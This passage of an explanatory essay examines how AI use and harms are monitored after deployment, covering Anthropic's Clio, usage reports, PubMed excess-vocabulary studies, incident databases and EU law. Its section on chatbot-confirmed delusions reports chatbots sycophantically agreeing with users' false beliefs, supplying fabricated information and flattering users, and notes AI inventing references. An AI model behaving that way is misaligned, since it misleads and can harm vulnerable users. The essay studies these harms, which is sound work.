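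Nobody has to choose Clio's groups in advance, so it is a fairly pure form of surveillance monitoring. It is also cheap, at about $49 for 100,000 conversations. In the team's test on nearly 20,000 invented conversations with known topics, Clio put 94 per cent in the right category, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing.

Building websites and mobile apps was the largest category in a million real conversations, at just over 10 per cent. Clio also revealed a network of automated accounts producing search-engine spam. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, and the abuse became visible only when Clio grouped similar requests from many accounts.

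Tamkin and colleagues say they designed Clio partly to find "unknown unknowns". Before the 2024 US elections, they used it to look for unforeseen risks in conversations about politics. Most of the activity Anthropic removed as a result was general campaigning work, which its rules already prohibited. Clio has helped to enforce existing rules, but these cases are weak evidence that it can find harms nobody had thought of.

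To protect privacy, Clio normally discards groups that contain too few accounts or conversations. This makes new harms harder to detect, because the first cases would probably form a small group. NASA's software, by contrast, kept the ozone readings it flagged. Anthropic switches this protection off for safety investigations, but Tamkin and colleagues accept that Clio is still no use for finding rare events, however serious.

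Anthropic has since published usage analyses as a regular series. Anthropic (2026), in *Economic primitives*, introduced measures of five things, including how complex users' tasks are and how much users let Claude decide. The Decoder reports that the ten most common tasks fell from 24 per cent of use in November 2025 to 19 per cent three months later. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) replaced week-long samples with continuous daily ones, which showed how use varied by date. Personal use rose from about 35 per cent of conversations on weekdays to almost 50 per cent at weekends, and on 14 April, the day before the American tax deadline, questions about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May.

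OpenAI's main study of ChatGPT covered 1.5 million conversations, when 700 million people used the chatbot each week. The HBS AI Institute at Harvard says that no one on the research team saw the content of any message. According to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, people used it largely for everyday tasks such as finding information and getting practical advice. Programming was much less prominent than in the Claude data, so neither company's records represent AI use in general.

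### Incident reports and job figures

The OECD, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a group of non-profit organisations each maintain a public database of AI incidents independently of AI companies. Researchers have used such databases to classify the harms that AI can do. But Rao and colleagues report that each database has its own criteria, and participants in their workshops complained that the field relies too much on news coverage. A rise in recorded incidents could therefore reflect either more harm from AI or more reporting on it.

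Incident reports are also poorly suited to harms spread thinly over many people. Suppose AI software lowers every applicant's chance of getting a job interview from 10 per cent to 9. Among a million applicants, 10,000 would lose an interview, but none of them could tell that the software was the cause.

Employment statistics can pick up a harm of this kind without anyone having to report it, but they don't reveal its cause. If a country loses call-centre jobs, for example, employers may have automated the work or moved it somewhere cheaper.

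In *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, a report for the non-profit Partnership on AI, Pratt and Tanjaya accept that it may be impossible to trace such changes to a particular model. They think the indicators are still worth following because they can reveal emerging patterns. The Indian bird surveys similarly revealed a decline in vultures, but finding the cause required a second investigation, which included testing the birds' kidneys. Finding the cause of a pattern in the AI indicators would also require a second investigation.

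### Excess words in medical abstracts

The US National Library of Medicine runs PubMed so that doctors and scientists can search the medical literature. The database also turned out to contain a good record of when authors began writing with AI.

Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, borrowed their method from studies of excess mortality, which compare the deaths in a pandemic with the number expected from earlier years. They did the same with words. From 15.1 million English abstracts published between 2010 and 2024, they calculated the share of each year's abstracts that contained each word. For 26,657 reasonably common words, they then extended a straight line through the shares for 2021 and 2022:

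expected share in 2024 = share in 2022 + 2 × (share in 2022 − share in 2021)

They did not use 2023 because OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, so AI could already have affected that year's abstracts.

The word "delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts in 2024 as expected. "Potential" was already common, so its relative increase was much smaller, but the share of abstracts containing it was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected.

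Scientific vocabulary changes every year, so Kobak and colleagues repeated the calculation for each year back to 2013. Until 2019, no word exceeded its expected share by more than one percentage point. In 2021, during the COVID pandemic, 190 words met their definition of excess use, and nearly all were related to subject matter, such as "respiratory". In 2024, 454 words met it, of which 379 were matters of style, mostly verbs and adjectives. A new research topic would not explain a tenfold increase in the use of a word like "showcasing".

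If the share of abstracts containing "potential" is 5.2 percentage points higher than expected, AI probably helped write at least 5.2 per cent of all abstracts. Counting abstracts that contain any of several words raises this minimum. A set of 291 rarer style words gave 13.6 per cent, and a separate set of ten common ones, including "crucial" and "insights", gave 13.4. Kobak and colleagues took the average, 13.5 per cent, which is at least 200,000 papers a year. The minimum was about 7 per cent for *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, and 41 per cent for computational papers from China. These differences don't necessarily reflect how much each group used AI, because native English speakers may be better at removing these words.

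Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, found a way to get closer to the true figure. In December 2025, 50 per cent of abstracts in their sample contained the word "these", compared with an expected 33 per cent. The gap is 17 points, but about a third of the AI-assisted abstracts would have contained "these" anyway and so add nothing to the gap. The minimum share of AI-assisted abstracts is therefore

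(observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = 0.17 / 0.67 ≈ 25 per cent

The result is still a minimum, because it assumes that every AI-assisted abstract contains the word. With a large enough set of words, nearly every AI-assisted abstract will contain at least one of them, so the minimum comes close to the real share. In simulations where the real share was known, the method was never wrong by more than two percentage points. The team applied it to 1.2 million open-access papers.

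| Part of the paper | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 9% | 31% | 53% | 68% |
| Methods | 11% | 29% | 46% | 54% |
| Discussion | 14% | 43% | 68% | 78% |
| Anywhere in the main text | 19% | 52% | 77% | 89% |

These are shares of papers in which AI helped with writing or editing, perhaps only with a few sentences. The simulations also assume that the expected share is right, which becomes less certain every year. Holzwarth and colleagues extrapolate from 2018–2022, and since then some people have picked up words typical of chatbots while others have started to avoid them. Publishing a list of telltale words probably leads people to avoid them sooner, much as some German farmers planted flower strips once they knew that scientists were trapping insects nearby.

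PubMed has most of the advantages of the Halley ozone record. The library kept it for another purpose, it covers many years before the change, and anyone can reanalyse it without asking an AI company. It also produced results quickly. *The Economist* covered an early version of the first study in June 2024, nineteen months after ChatGPT appeared. But the archive only measured scientists' use of chatbots and did not reveal it, because people already suspected it. The archive also does not show whether this use is harmful. AI helps authors who struggle with English, but it also invents references.

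### Delusions that chatbots confirmed

During long conversations with a chatbot, some people have come to believe that they are the target of a conspiracy or have a divine mission, and the chatbot has agreed with them. This harm came to light mainly through people's own accounts. The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested in 2023 that chatbots might set off delusions in people prone to psychosis. In 2025 he reported that users and their worried relatives had written to him about such cases.

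Researchers had also known since 2023 that chatbots tend towards *sycophancy*, agreeing with users or flattering them at the expense of accuracy. Companies train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people like to hear that they are right. The relevant knowledge was split between one group that knew about psychosis and another that knew about sycophancy, and there is little sign that anyone combined the two in a test before release.

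Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, then measured how common the problem was. They used Clio's methods on 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, but wrote their categories in advance, so this was targeted monitoring. An AI model graded each relevant conversation for its potential to distort the user's view of reality. The worst grade, for chatbots that confirmed delusions or supplied fabricated information, went to 0.076 per cent of conversations. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000. Another figure, 0.048 per cent, was the share of conversations that showed signs that a user had adopted a false belief or acted on one.

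Because this category is so rare, small grading errors matter a lot. If the model wrongly gave the worst grade to one ordinary conversation in 2,000, about two-thirds of the cases would be false. Sharma and colleagues found that more than 95 per cent of the model's grades were within one level of human judgements. That is reassuring about the grading in general but doesn't establish the error rate for the worst grade.

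The cause of these distortions is harder to establish than their frequency. In most groups of conversations with a risk of distortion, users sought confirmation and built on it, and the distortion grew as the conversation went on. A chatbot could have created the delusion, strengthened it, or merely been in use while it developed. To tell which, researchers would need to follow people over months, but for privacy reasons Sharma and colleagues could examine only single conversations.

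They also looked at conversations that users submitted with feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with a moderate or severe risk of some kind of distortion seemed to rise, especially after May 2025, when Anthropic released two new models. The new models may have caused the rise, but so may a change in which users sent feedback or in how much people trusted AI.

Companies began to respond before anyone had settled the cause. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days, after users complained that it flattered them too much. Preventing the problem in training is harder. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up to risky conversations more often than to others. A company that relied on those ratings to monitor quality would have mistaken the risky conversations for good ones.

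### How far the environmental comparison holds

An ozone observer may need decades to separate a trend from noise. AI companies have so much data that random noise is hardly a problem. Sharma and colleagues' sample contained about 1,140 conversations with the worst grade for distorting reality, and chance alone would change that number by about 3 per cent (√1,140 ≈ 34). The error in comparing two such weeks is √2 times larger, or 4.2 per cent. By the earlier rule that a change must be 3.3 errors to be detectable with 90 per cent power, the company could notice a rise of

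3.3 × 4.2 ≈ 14 per cent

from one week to the next. But between those two weeks it might have released a new model, attracted different users, or changed the AI that does the grading. Each of these is a break in the record, like a new instrument at a weather station, and AI companies make such changes several times a year. By June 2026 Anthropic had to revise its methods because ordinary chats no longer captured how people used Claude, which now often worked on long tasks by itself.

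A company could run its old and new grading software side by side, as Shanklin did with his spectrophotometers, if it kept a fixed set of old conversations for both to grade. The set would also serve as a specimen bank for harms not yet known. However, companies delete many conversations to protect their users, and some business customers' contracts forbid keeping any. One alternative is WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations that users agreed to share, but those users may not be typical.

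Comparison groups are disappearing too. The estimate of human deaths from the loss of India's vultures relied on districts that had never had many vultures. Few such places remain for AI. If a share *a* of one group uses AI and a share *b* of another does, and the full effect of using it is *e*, then a comparison of the two groups shows only

difference = (a − b) × e

Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 85 per cent of South Korean papers and 28 per cent of British papers in 2025 had help from AI. Because these shares differ by 57 percentage points, comparing the two countries would reveal 57 per cent of any effect AI has on, say, the number of errors. If the shares rise to 95 and 85 per cent, the comparison will reveal only 10 per cent of the effect, and researchers will need about 32 times as many papers to detect it. The comparison would also miss any effect on people who don't use AI,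 such as a call-centre worker whose employer does. Researchers who want an unexposed baseline therefore have to collect it early, and it is already too late to start collecting one for scientific writing.

The most familiar problem is that companies hold the data. Pratt and Tanjaya found that model providers collect some information about the effects of their products but generally don't share it. Participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops pointed out that companies have little incentive to report incidents. 3M was in a similar position in 1975, when it could identify the fluorine compound in people's blood and academic scientists could not. AI is harder to monitor than PFOS in one respect, because anyone with suitable hardware can run a freely downloadable model, and then no company sees the conversations.

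### Proposals and legal duties

Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, proposed that governments connect three kinds of information: where organisations have adopted AI, how people use it, and what happens afterwards. For example, a government might ask companies how much AI each region uses and compare the answers with regional employment. Britain's Office for National Statistics already receives aggregated data from payment companies, and a 2017 law lets it compel businesses to answer surveys. Employment figures are weakest at showing what caused a change. Linking them to records of AI use would help, although regions that adopt AI early probably differ in other ways too.

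Two years later, much of this was still missing. Rao and colleagues drew on 87 papers and three workshops, with about 200 outside experts, and mostly recorded gaps. They found no agreed standards for what to monitor, no central place to report problems, and few good measures of benefit or harm to people. Some participants worried about the *streetlight effect*, the habit of searching where data are easy to get. Chat logs, for example, are plentiful but contain very little about what happens to people afterwards.

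The EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, to monitor them after sale (Article 72) and report serious incidents (Article 73). Makers of the most capable general-purpose models must also report serious incidents (Article 55). All these duties concern particular systems, and the reporting duties apply only when someone can connect an event to one of those systems. Call-centre jobs could disappear, or millions of people could gradually change how they form opinions, without any single event that a company would have to report.

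The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, comes closer to monitoring society. According to Stein and colleagues, it aims to link platforms' decisions about removing content to the overall level of misinformation.

### The civil-liberties objection

Monitoring how people use AI raises privacy concerns that sampling fish from a lake does not. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and politics, and a system that searches these conversations for unknown problems has no natural limit on what it may examine. Stein and Dunlop, who support monitoring, warn that governments would limit political freedom by scanning people's chats, especially where politics is becoming more authoritarian. They compare the extreme case to a much-criticised proposal to scan WhatsApp messages on users' phones.

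In an audit of 5,000 conversations, none of the group descriptions that reached Clio's analysts contained private information. But Tamkin and colleagues say they cannot offer a formal guarantee of privacy, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) is about extracting private information from such summaries. A description can also expose a community without identifying anyone in it.

The purpose of a monitoring system can also expand. In 2024 Clio did not support analysis by location, partly to prevent misuse. Anthropic's usage reports now compare countries, which is useful for economists and probably harmless at that scale. Comparing towns would be more useful but also more dangerous. For safety investigations, authorised staff can already trace Clio's results to individual accounts, and the election project shows that they can examine political conversations. Anthropic had a defensible reason for that project,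 but a government could use the same method to look for dissent.

Surveillance could also bias the data. If people expect someone to read their chats, those with the most to hide or fear will say less, and their problems will look rarer than they are.

Public archives such as PubMed, employment statistics and surveys avoid much of this, because nobody has to search private conversations. In its June 2026 report, Anthropic combined the two approaches by linking the survey answers of about 9,700 users to samples of their sessions. The people who delegated most to Claude were the most optimistic about their work. However, the survey covered only Claude users, so it missed anyone who had lost a job to AI and had no use for it.

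Stein and Dunlop mention the narrower option of monitoring only businesses that run autonomous AI agents or work in high-risk industries. This would avoid monitoring private chats, but it would not have detected the delusions, which developed there.
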